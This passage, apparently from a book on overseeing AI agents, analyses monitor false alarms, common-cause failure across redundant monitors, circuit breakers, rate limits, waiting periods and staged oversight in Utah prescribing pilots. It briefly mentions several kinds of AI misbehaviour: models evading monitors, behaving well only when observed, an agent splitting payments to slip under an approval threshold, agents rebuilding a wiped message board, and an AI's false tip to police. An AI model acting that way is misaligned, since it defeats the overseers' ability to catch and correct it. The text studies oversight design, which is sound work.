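where π is the share of all actions that are harmful, *s* is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches and *f* is its false alarm rate. When π is tiny, the false alarms swamp the real ones unless *f* is tiny too.

Reviewing every alarm takes 42 person-hours a day if each review lasts half a minute, and the company needs more than 50 full-time reviewers if each lasts five minutes. The monitor has cut the number of actions to review by a factor of 200, but review capacity is again the limit. The reviewers also see about 500 harmless actions for every harmful one, and people become reluctant to report a target when targets are rare.

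Catching more of the harmful actions would barely change this, since catching all of them would add only one real alarm every ten days. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 0.5 per cent to about 0.001 per cent.

The company could instead check the flagged actions with a second monitor. If that monitor keeps 95 per cent of the real alarms and 2 per cent of the false ones, about 9 real alarms and 100 false ones remain each day, which one person can review in an hour. But the two monitors together miss about 0.6 harmful actions a day, compared with 0.1 for the original monitor alone. The calculation assumes that the two monitors do not make the same mistakes.

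Auto mode mostly avoids the problem by sending its alarms to the agent instead of to people. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, an agent would take about 5,000 actions to reach 20 blocks from false alarms alone. After a false alarm, the agent can therefore usually retry without involving the user.

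However, the real alarms also go back to the agent. If agents made ten harmful attempts a day and auto mode missed 17 per cent of them, it would block about eight, but nobody would find out why the agents had made those attempts unless someone read the log.

### Can a narrow monitor judge a general AI?

Yampolskiy writes that a narrow AI may lack the breadth to monitor a general one. The best argument for this comes from his discussion of surprising capabilities, which developers sometimes discover only when a user happens to ask for them. A model may also acquire new skills after its release, so people can't write rules in advance against every kind of harm it might cause.

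For example, a monitor that enforced only Anthropic's instructions to the model might have let through the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because those instructions did not mention inventing a witness statement.

One response is to use a broader AI as the monitor. Human slowness then no longer matters, because an AI monitor can match the agent's speed, read everything the agent does and run for as long as somebody maintains it. This answers Yampolskiy's points about reaction times and human lifespans, as well as his claim that agents of very different speeds cannot interact.

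His other arguments also apply to AI monitors, which his definition of monitorability covers. An AI monitor cannot reliably predict a capability that has never appeared, or find a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. A system might also behave well only when observed, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. Some newer AI models are better at evading monitors than earlier ones. A monitor broad enough to judge everything a general AI does is itself a general AI that somebody has to monitor.

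Most of these obstacles make it hard to predict what a system will do, and a monitor does not always need to predict that. Every test before release might miss a backdoor. But if someone later uses it to make an AI agent send $1 million to a stranger, a $1,000 payment limit stops the transfer.

Such a limit works without understanding the agent's plan. Similarly, Auto GCAS works without determining why the pilot is diving, and Lean's kernel checks a proof without analysing its strategy. Claude Code also has rules that the user cannot waive in auto mode, such as one against sending secrets to outside services. These rules are less certain to work than a payment limit, because the classifier has to recognise what the agent is sending.

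In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider examined monitors that only watch a program's steps and stop it if it is about to break a rule. These monitors can enforce rules that forbid something, provided the steps so far are enough to show that the next one would be a violation. For example, they can enforce "Never spend more than $1,000 a day" but not "Always finish the job eventually", because a program might still finish however long it has been running.

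Stopping also has to be safe. Auto GCAS has a good escape manoeuvre, but a monitor that halts an agent halfway through reorganising a database may leave the database unusable.

Yampolskiy's premise is therefore wrong as a general rule, but it holds for many important harms. A narrow monitor can judge a general AI when the harm involves crossing a threshold that a machine can measure, but a summary of a police file can leave out the crucial detail without crossing any such threshold. Auto mode falls in between, since it often recognises a dangerous command but has more trouble working out what the user meant to allow, which takes broader understanding.

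Designers can sometimes replace a rule that needs judgement with a simpler one that does not. It is hard to build a monitor that recognises every message that could mislead a murder investigation, but easy to cut test agents off from the internet, as Anthropic did after the false tip. The simpler rule covers harms that nobody has thought of, but it stops the agents from doing anything useful online.

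## When another monitor adds more risk than it removes

In 1966 the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan partly melted after a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give this as an example of a safeguard that directly caused an accident. A company whose AI monitor misses some harmful actions may want to add a second monitor, but it needs a way to tell whether the second one will help.

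### Why safeguards can backfire

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both *complex* and *tightly coupled*. The parts of a complex system can affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see, and a change in one part of a tightly coupled system quickly changes others. The trading programs in the Flash Crash were tightly coupled because each program's sales moved prices, and the other programs responded within seconds.

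In such a system, small failures combine and spread before the operators understand them. A new safeguard is another part that can interact with all the others. Ten parts form 45 pairs, and an eleventh brings that to 55. Perrow concluded that people should not build systems of this kind if an accident would be catastrophic.

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guards at nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan described three more specific ways safeguards can backfire. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes much of the argument.

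Adding a safeguard can increase risk because its failure can disable the others. Sagan's example is a jet that can fly on a single engine, where 40 per cent of engine failures, such as fires, also destroy the other engines. If each engine has a small chance *p* of failing on a flight, a jet with one engine has a chance *p* of losing all power. With two engines the chance is about 0.8*p*, because either can fail and 40 per cent of those failures destroy the other. With three it is about 1.2*p*, more than with one engine. The 40 per cent figure is illustrative, but Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it decided to put two engines on the 777.

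People may also relax when they know there is a backup, and if the backup is weak, adding it can let more harmful actions through. Suppose a reviewer misses 10 per cent of harmful actions, the company adds a monitor that misses half, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the reviewer stays as careful as before, together they miss 5 per cent. If the reviewer relaxes and starts missing 30 per cent, together they miss 15 per cent, which is more than the reviewer missed alone. A monitor that misses only 10 per cent would bring the total down to 3 per cent even with the relaxed reviewer.

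Finally, people may use the extra safety to take more risk. Sagan interprets the Challenger launch this way. Managers at Morton Thiokol dropped their support for a delay after a NASA official reminded them that the booster joint had a second O-ring. But the cold made both rings less flexible. Vaughan explains the same decision by the gradual normalisation of deviance, and both explanations could be partly right.

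### The case for more layers

In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers including Todd La Porte, Paula Consolini and Karlene Roberts studied "high-reliability organisations", such as US air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which seemed to run hazardous operations with few accidents. They attributed this to a shared commitment to safety, learning from near misses, and extensive redundancy. Gene Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts reported in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) that even the most junior sailor on a carrier's deck had a duty to stop flight operations if they saw a danger, and would not be punished for a false alarm.

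Dulac and colleagues reply that these organisations are not tightly coupled, so they do not refute Perrow. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to have time to correct a mistake, and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert a landing, so the sailor's false alarm does little harm. But they also think Perrow was too pessimistic, because he considered little besides adding safeguards to make a system safer, when engineers can often remove the hazard or simplify the design instead.

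Some added layers have clearly prevented deaths. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system has saved at least a dozen pilots. The evidence from surgery is more mixed. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Alex Haynes and colleagues, 2009) reported that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients after eight hospitals introduced a checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario that had adopted checklists and found only a small fall, from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could have been chance. A layer that works in one place may add little in another, perhaps because staff there already did the checks or ticked the boxes without doing them.

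*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) shows how much Sagan's conclusion about guards depends on his assumptions. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then about 84 per cent effective, and six are useless. If each extra guard instead lowers every guard's effectiveness by 5 per cent of its current level, five guards together are about 99 per cent effective. Nobody had data to show which assumption was closer to the truth.

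Later work did not settle the matter. Ghaffarzadegan's simulation in *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but a simulation cannot show how strong they are at a real site. Bunn suggested finding out through exercises with mock attackers.

### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose a company has three monitors, each of which misses 10 per cent of harmful actions, and an action gets through only if all three miss it. If their misses are independent, the share that gets through is

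0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

Now suppose that 30 per cent of each monitor's misses come from a cause that affects all three, such as a type of attack that none of their designers had considered. This is a **common-cause failure**, the failure of several safeguards together for one shared reason. If *q* is each monitor's miss rate, *β* (beta) is the share of its misses with a common cause and *n* is the number of monitors, the share that gets through is roughly

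βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

The common cause lets through 0.3 × 0.1 = 3 per cent of harmful actions. The monitors' separate mistakes add 0.07³, or about 0.03 per cent. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, about 30 get through, instead of the one that would if the monitors failed independently.

| Monitors | Get through if independent | Get through if 30% of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.5% |
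| 3 | 0.1% | 3.03% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 3.002% |

The second monitor is very useful, but the third and fourth add almost nothing. A NASA paper, *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, similarly states that a system's failure rate cannot fall below its rate of common-cause failures, however many backups it has. Reducing the shared part from 30 to 10 per cent of misses would cut the combined miss rate of three monitors to about 1.1 per cent, which adding more monitors could not achieve.

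Extra monitors also raise more false alarms. If each monitor flags 0.5 per cent of harmless actions and any one of them can block an action, three monitors block up to 1.5 per cent of harmless actions. The company could require two of the three to agree before blocking. That would almost eliminate false alarms if they were independent, but the monitors would miss 2.8 per cent of harmful actions even if their misses had no common cause.

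### Programs and models that fail together

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed making software safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program, then choosing the output by a vote among the versions. This works best if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million test cases.

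The average version failed on about 0.07 per cent of cases. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that some programmers had made the same logical error, while others had made different errors that caused failures on the same inputs, because those inputs were hard to handle correctly. Giving the programmers different tools might therefore not have helped much.

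Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had limited their conclusion to the problem they tested, and the experiment did not show that voting is useless. Their published counts imply that a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would have failed about 19 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the reduction would have been more than 600-fold.

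Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, so people have started experimenting with many versions of the same program. A company can add AI monitors just as cheaply, but the monitors may share training data and methods.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. A stronger monitor may therefore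 be less independent than the weak one it replaces.

The same study had models judge other models' answers. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer. A monitor might approve an agent's mistake for the same reason.

Some of this agreement probably reflects wrong answers that would also tempt people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. If the models' errors are equally large, averaging the three forecasts shrinks the typical error by only 8 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for three people whose errors correlate at 0.2. One of the models, GPT-4o, was already old by 2026.

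*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that their majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions. The best model was right on 90.5 per cent, so adding the other 14 made the answers less accurate. All 15 were wrong on 1.6 per cent of the questions, or about one in 60. If each had independently been wrong half the time, this would have happened on only about one question in 33,000.

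But on 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right. Voting on a legal question doesn't reveal which model that is, but a company doesn't need to know this if it lets any single monitor block an action. It can then stop a danger that only one monitor detects, though it also has to deal with false alarms from all of them.

None of these studies tested models as monitors of AI agents, so they do not establish how large the shared part would be there, but they make it unsafe to assume it is zero. Monitors can also miss the same problems because they lack the same information. If a second model, like auto mode's classifier, never sees the results of an agent's actions, it will also miss any problem that only those results reveal.

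### Two safeguards, opposite orders

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev 154 airliner collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart, and both planes carried TCAS, an automatic collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units coordinate and tell one crew to climb and the other to descend.

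This timeline comes from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators. Times are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | A warning alerts a controller in Karlsruhe, who cannot reach Zurich by phone |
| 21:33:49 | Last moment for a routine order from Zurich to keep the required separation |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
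| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb. The captain answered that the controller was "guiding us down", and they kept descending. The Boeing's crew obeyed their own TCAS instruction and descended too.

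Either safeguard alone would probably have prevented the collision. The controller's order to descend came late, but the Tupolev had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of impact, so if the Boeing had stayed level, it would have passed well above. TCAS worked as designed, and the BFU believes the Tupolev's crew would have followed it if the controller had not already told them to descend. The accident came from the combination of the two safeguards, as Perrow's theory would predict.

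The crew had no clear rule for choosing between TCAS and the controller. Their manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but another passage gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. Their simulators were not equipped for TCAS practice. James Albright's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* describes a near miss in Japan 17 months earlier, between two airliners carrying a total of 677 people, in which a controller had also contradicted TCAS.

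Other layers had failed before TCAS gave its instructions. Maintenance work had disabled the Zurich controller's visual conflict alert and the direct phone lines. A second controller was resting, which managers had tolerated at quiet times for years. The remaining controller was handling two workstations and did not know that the visual alert was off.

In November 2003, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the International Civil Aviation Organization established that TCAS instructions take precedence over a controller's. This works because TCAS coordinates both aircraft, while a controller may not know what instructions the pilots have received from it. Automation should not always take precedence, though. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado followed their automation when it was mistaken, and headquarters might have had better information. Designers should decide in advance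 which safeguard takes precedence, based on which is likely to have better information.

### The update that passed its check

CrowdStrike's Falcon security software monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the core of Windows, where it can monitor and block almost anything, but where a serious fault can crash the whole machine. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update. Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million computers, and airlines and hospitals were among the organisations affected.

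CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. A definition file listed 21 inputs that rules for recognising suspicious activity could use, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the twenty-first input, so the program never had to read it. One of the new rules in the update required a specific value, so the program tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

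CrowdStrike had an automatic validator to catch faulty updates, but the validator was also written for 21 inputs. It checked the rules against the same mistaken definition they were based on, so one mistake made both the update and its check fail. Running the new rules on a single ordinary computer would probably have revealed the fault, because that test doesn't depend on the definition being right.

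CrowdStrike sent the update to customers without a staged rollout. Speed mattered because these updates are meant to protect computers from new kinds of attack, but sending this one first to 1 per cent of the affected computers would have limited the first wave to about 85,000 crashes. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, too late for the computers that had already crashed. Technicians had to repair many of them by hand, and it took ten days for about 99 per cent of the sensors to come back online. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollouts and made the program check how many inputs it has.

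### Too many alarms at Milford Haven

Safeguards can also do harm when they all work as designed at the same time. On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up in the plant. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, causing 26 minor injuries.

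The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven. Each operator faced a new alarm about every five seconds, which was enough time to silence it but not to work out what it meant. The plant's designers had marked 87 per cent of its alarms as high priority, which made the label almost meaningless. In the summary of its report, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, HSE also blames poor maintenance, a change to the plant that nobody had assessed, displays without a useful overview, and attempts to keep the unit running when staff should have shut it down.

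Each new alarm takes attention from all the others, even though somebody probably had a good reason for adding it. The person who adds it isn't the one who has to divide their attention. Software makes this worse because another warning takes almost no effort to produce, as Citigroup's list of 711 warnings showed.

### A test for adding a layer

A layer is worth adding if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds the harm it is expected to cause. For one year, the net benefit is

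N · H · (m₀ − m₁) − (F · c + A + r · L)

Here *N* is the number of harmful actions that agents attempt, *H* is the average harm from one that gets through, and m₀ and m₁ are the shares that get through without and with the new layer. *F* is the number of false stops, and *c* is the loss from each. *A* is the loss from the attention the layer takes up, *r* is the chance that the layer itself causes a serious failure, and *L* is the damage if it does.

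Suppose a company's agents attempt 20 harmful actions a year, each of which would cost $50,000. Its monitor misses 10 per cent of them, and the company is considering a second monitor with the same miss rate. The second monitor would cause 2,000 false stops a year at $10 each, and staff would spend $10,000 worth of time reviewing them. The monitor would also have a 1 per cent chance of causing an outage that costs $500,000. Its expected cost is $20,000 + $10,000 + $5,000 = $35,000.

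| Share of misses with a common cause | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| 30% | $65,000 | $30,000 |
| 90% | $10,000 | −$25,000 |

The company breaks even when about 64 per cent of misses are shared. But if an outage would cost $5 million instead of $500,000, the expected cost rises to $80,000, and the monitor is not worth adding even if only 30 per cent of misses are shared. A company can rarely estimate *r* well for something that has never happened, so it should ask how bad the worst failure could be and limit the damage directly, for example by updating the monitor on a few machines first.

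The calculation also leaves out changes in people's behaviour. If managers respond to the second monitor by giving agents access to the payroll, *N* and *H* both rise, and the company may end up with more expected harm than it started with.

Monitors share fewer failures when they use different methods and different data. A payment limit and a language model are unlikely to fail for the same reason, but two language models that read the same log are much more likely to, even if different companies made them. A check against the bank's records can catch a payment that the agent's log leaves out.

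A simple layer has fewer ways to fail and is easier to test. The company also needs to decide in advance how to resolve conflicts. If a monitor blocks a deletion and an employee approves it, the block could stand until a second person has checked the backup. That gives the decision to someone with more information, and a mistaken delay does little damage.

Regular trials can measure how much a second monitor adds, which the company would otherwise have to guess. Suppose it plants 200 harmful commands where they can do no damage, and each monitor misses 20. If the misses were independent, both would miss about two of the same commands. If they both miss 12, the second monitor catches only eight of the 20 the first missed. The trials should also include people and disagreements between safeguards, since the Tupolev's crew had never practised with TCAS in a simulator. Bunn points out that guards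 in an exercise know they are being tested, which hides some of the slackness that Sagan worried about. Unannounced trials are therefore better where they are safe.

Trials can also show which layers to remove, such as an alarm that takes up attention but never changes what anyone does. Before adding a monitor to catch agents that delete the customer database, the company can ask whether the agents need permission to delete it.

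## Slowing machines to a pace people can follow

An overseer can prevent a harm only by responding within the intervention window. Designers can lengthen that window by slowing the machine down or delaying its actions. Stock exchanges have the most experience with this, and it hasn't always calmed their markets.

### Trading halts and price limits

US share prices fell by more than a fifth on 19 October 1987. Exchanges then introduced *circuit breakers*, rules that stop all trading after a large fall. Under the US rules in use since 2013, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent. A *price limit* lets trading continue, but only at prices within a set range.

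Exchanges fix these levels in advance so that no official has to decide during a panic whether to halt trading. A 15-minute halt gives people time to act, unlike the five-second pause of 2010. *Critical Market Crashes* explains that brokers can use the time to contact their clients, get new instructions or more money from them, and check that everyone can pay.

The main objection to halts is the *magnet effect*. Investors who fear that a halt will trap them have a reason to sell before it starts, and their selling makes the halt more likely. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with a circuit breaker and finds that prices swing much more as they approach the trigger. Data from real markets supported this prediction.

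China introduced a circuit breaker in January 2016. A fall of 5 per cent stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 per cent closed the market for the day. The market hit both levels on 4 January and again on 7 January, when it closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule the next day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and made it more volatile. The two levels were so close together that investors who returned after the 15-minute halt had little time to sell before the market closed for the day.

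The circuit breaker also seems to have interacted with the older price limits on individual Chinese shares. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a few shares that rose to their daily limit during the collapse. By one measure, that limit's pull on their prices was six times as strong when the whole market was within 3 per cent of a halt.

Other evidence is more favourable. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that limits on individual shares calmed trading, though it describes earlier research as divided. In the United States, market-wide halts stopped trading on four days in March 2020. The index closed below the 7 per cent level on three of those days but never fell to the 13 per cent level. Nobody knows how far prices would have fallen without the halts, so they may have helped or made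 no difference.

Halts can also move a disturbance elsewhere. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted individual shares and funds 1,278 times. Traders normally buy a fund and sell the shares it holds, or the reverse, which keeps the fund's price close to the value of those shares. With some of the shares halted, traders could not value the funds properly, and some funds fell far below the value of their holdings. Halting one of several AI agents that depend on one another could cause a similar problem. A company that stops its purchasing agent but leaves its sales agent running may sell goods it doesn't have.

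Better design might reduce the magnet effect. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trading when prices become too volatile instead of when they reach a set level, and this helped in its mathematical model. Overall, halts seem to give people time more reliably than they calm prices.

### Speed bumps and batch auctions

Some exchanges slow trading all the time. IEX, a US exchange, sends incoming orders through a coil of optical fibre that delays them by 350 microseconds. The delay gives IEX's computers time to update certain prices before fast traders can exploit old ones. It doesn't help anyone supervise the trading, because a person's simple reaction time is about 660 times longer.

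A *batch auction* goes further by collecting orders for a fixed interval, then matching them all at a single price. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed holding such auctions as often as every 100 milliseconds. Under continuous trading, a trader who is one millisecond faster than a rival can win every race to respond to news. With an auction every 100 milliseconds, that lead matters only if the news arrives in the last millisecond before an auction, which happens about 1 per cent of the time.

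Budish and colleagues studied two investments that follow the same share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When one price moved before the other, a fast trader could profit from the difference. These opportunities typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each hardly changed. Traders had spent heavily on speed to compete for the same profits.

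Investors cannot trade between auctions, so they risk prices moving while they wait. Auctions every tenth of a second are still too fast for a person to follow. The exchange would have to hold them minutes apart to give people time to think, and the longer wait would cost investors much more.

### Limits on spending and speed

A company can also limit how much an agent may do in a given time. A common method gives the agent an allowance that refills at a steady rate. If the allowance starts at *b* and refills at a rate *r*, the agent can spend at most

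b + r · R

during a response time *R*. Consider an office agent with an allowance of $200 that refills at $50 an hour. If the agent starts buying useless supplies in the evening and nobody stops it for 12 hours, it can waste at most $200 + 12 × $50 = $800. Without a limit, it could empty the account.

Such a limit also stops a fault from growing exponentially. A fault that doubles every minute soon grows too fast for any overseer to correct, but once it reaches the limit, its growth rate stops rising. Corrections then no longer have to arrive within 1.44 doubling times, and even a slow overseer can bring the fault under control.

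Limiting a machine's speed also slows its useful work. If Knight Capital's system had been limited to 10 trades a second instead of averaging 1,500, and its losses had fallen in proportion, the firm would have lost about $3 million instead of more than $460 million. But Knight handled orders for a large part of the US market, so such a low limit would have crippled its normal business.

The company also has to limit its agents' combined activity, because 700 agents that may each send ten messages an hour can send 7,000 in total. An agent that can create helper agents or open new accounts may get around an individual limit without trying to.

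### Waiting periods and undoing

Only some actions need to be slow. Amazon's cloud service makes customers wait 7 to 30 days before it deletes the encryption keys that protect their data, and they can cancel during that time. The wait makes sense because nobody can read the data once the keys are gone. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they suspect fraud.

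To be useful, a waiting period must be longer than the gap between checks plus the response time. If staff check pending deletions at 5 p.m. on Friday and again at 9 a.m. on Monday, and need three hours to deal with a problem, the wait must exceed 67 hours. Waiting periods also delay urgent actions. An agent that finds a leaked password should replace it at once, before an attacker can use it.

Designers can sometimes avoid the wait by making an action reversible. In *Sagas* (1987), the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem split long database jobs into steps and paired each step with a second action that compensates for it. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but then finds that the conference is full, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. It should make any non-refundable booking last, after everything else has succeeded.

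Compensating for an action does not always restore the original situation. An airline may keep a fee after a booking is cancelled, and a cancelled order may already have affected a supplier's plans. Keeping old copies takes up storage and can conflict with a person's right to have data deleted.

Undoing the effects may also leave the cause in place. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that after OpenAI rebuilt the service its agents had misused in July 2026 and wiped their message board, the agents built a new board within days.

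In *Regulating AI Agents*, legal scholars Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that an emergency stop needs a trigger that somebody has thought of in advance, and that undoing an action needs a known safe state to return to. The first objection is strongest for automatic stops, since a person can press a stop button for an unforeseen reason. The second is harder to answer, and it is a reason to hold irreversible actions before they happen.

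### Approval for a few actions

The remaining option is to require a person's approval only for important actions. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) recommend letting AI systems handle low-risk routine work alone, supervising them on moderate-risk tasks, and reserving high-risk decisions for people.

Requiring approval for only a few actions delays an agent much less than requiring it for all of them. An agent that takes 1,000 actions at ten seconds each finishes in under three hours. If a person spent half a minute approving each action, that would add more than eight hours. If only ten actions need approval and each request waits 15 minutes, the delay is two and a half hours. If the agent could submit all ten requests together, the delay would be only 15 minutes.

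The list is hard to write. Anthropic's list for the model behind the false tip in Philadelphia, for example, left out sending forms. A threshold can also fail if an agent divides its work in an unexpected way. If payments over $1,000 need approval, an agent may pay a $3,000 bill in four parts, perhaps only because it has learned that smaller payments go through faster. A limit on the daily total would catch this.

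### Utah's acne prescriptions

In autumn 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. The system chooses among preapproved treatments using photographs of the patient's face and answers to a fixed set of questions. It cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot in which oversight of an AI prescribing system loosens in three stages. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor reviews only a sample each week.

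The table shows the chance that at least one example of a fault comes up for review, assuming a weekly sample of 20 patients, a number invented for illustration.

| How often the fault occurs | Stage one (100 patients) | Stage two (500 patients) | One weekly sample of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 patient in 20 | 99% | over 99.9% | 64% |
| 1 patient in 100 | 63% | 99% | 18% |
| 1 patient in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 2% |

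While a doctor approves every prescription, they can stop a bad one before it reaches the patient. But 100 patients are only enough to reveal common faults. Acne treatments usually take weeks to work, so if patients sign up quickly, the doctor may review the 100th patient's prescription before anyone knows whether the treatment helped the first.

Daily review comes too late to stop a prescription, but a doctor can still phone the patient, which is probably soon enough for most unsuitable creams. Daily review would be less reassuring for a drug that could do serious harm within hours, so choosing acne creams is itself a safeguard.

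The weekly sample is mainly useful for spotting a general decline. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96 per cent of the system's recommendations in real cases. If disagreements rose from 4 to 8 per cent, reviewers would need about 190 cases to confirm the increase, which would take nine or ten weeks at 20 a week. A rise from 1 to 2 per cent would take about 40 weeks, longer than the sampling stage may last.

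None of these reviews can reveal a problem that is missing from the record. If a patient forgets to mention an allergy, or the photograph doesn't show a suspicious mole, the doctor who reads the file may miss it too. A follow-up call to some patients would help more than another reading of the same file.

A second Utah pilot, in which the company Legion's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, sets explicit standards for loosening oversight. The Utah Department of Commerce says doctors must agree with more than 98 per cent of the AI's first 250 decisions and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, followed by monthly random checks. A system with a true agreement rate of 96 per cent would have about a 3 per cent chance of passing the initial test. Nolla's system isn't necessarily worse, because choosing a new treatment leaves more room for reasonable doctors to disagree than renewing an old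 one. But a pass mark gives the state a reason to stop the process from advancing automatically.

Utah has some power over Nolla. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical or medical harm. But Nolla is responsible for its own monitoring, and ASCO reports that one of the doctors overseeing the pilot is Nolla's chief medical adviser.

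Requiring a person to approve every AI decision makes it easier for a state to keep a pilot running despite doubts. When Utah's medical board urged the state to suspend an earlier pilot by Doctronic, officials pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every prescription refill (Utah Department of Commerce, *Medical Board Doctronic Response*, 2026). This is a fair answer for that stage, but it doesn't settle whether the AI should later work without such approval.

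### Competition

One objection to all these methods is that anyone who waits for a person will lose to competitors who don't. Thomas Davenport, a management scholar quoted by MIT Sloan, expects companies to keep people in the loop because agents still make mistakes, but he says this undermines the productivity gains that agents are supposed to bring. Even if one company accepts that loss, its rivals may not.

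The objection is weaker when the wait is short compared with the rest of the job. An acne patient who would otherwise wait weeks for an appointment may not mind waiting an hour for a doctor's approval. Customers may also prefer a careful supplier, especially for work where mistakes are expensive.

In trading, a millisecond can decide who makes the profit, so a firm that waits alone will lose. But an exchange can make everyone wait, because it sees every order, can reject those that break its rules and can cancel trades afterwards. A firm that obeys a halt therefore knows its rivals on that exchange must obey too. Utah has similar power over its pilot programs because companies need its permission to let an AI prescribe medication.

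AI developers have no such referee. In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow it alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that each company can slow its own pace, but "none can slow the others." A government could impose a common limit on companies in its own country, but they might then fall behind foreign ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made this point about China.

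Rivals have sometimes accepted limits anyway. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 1987 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors visit missile sites. Missiles are large objects that inspectors can count, but whether a computer waits for human approval may depend on one software setting, which its owner can change after the inspectors leave.

### Autonomous weapons

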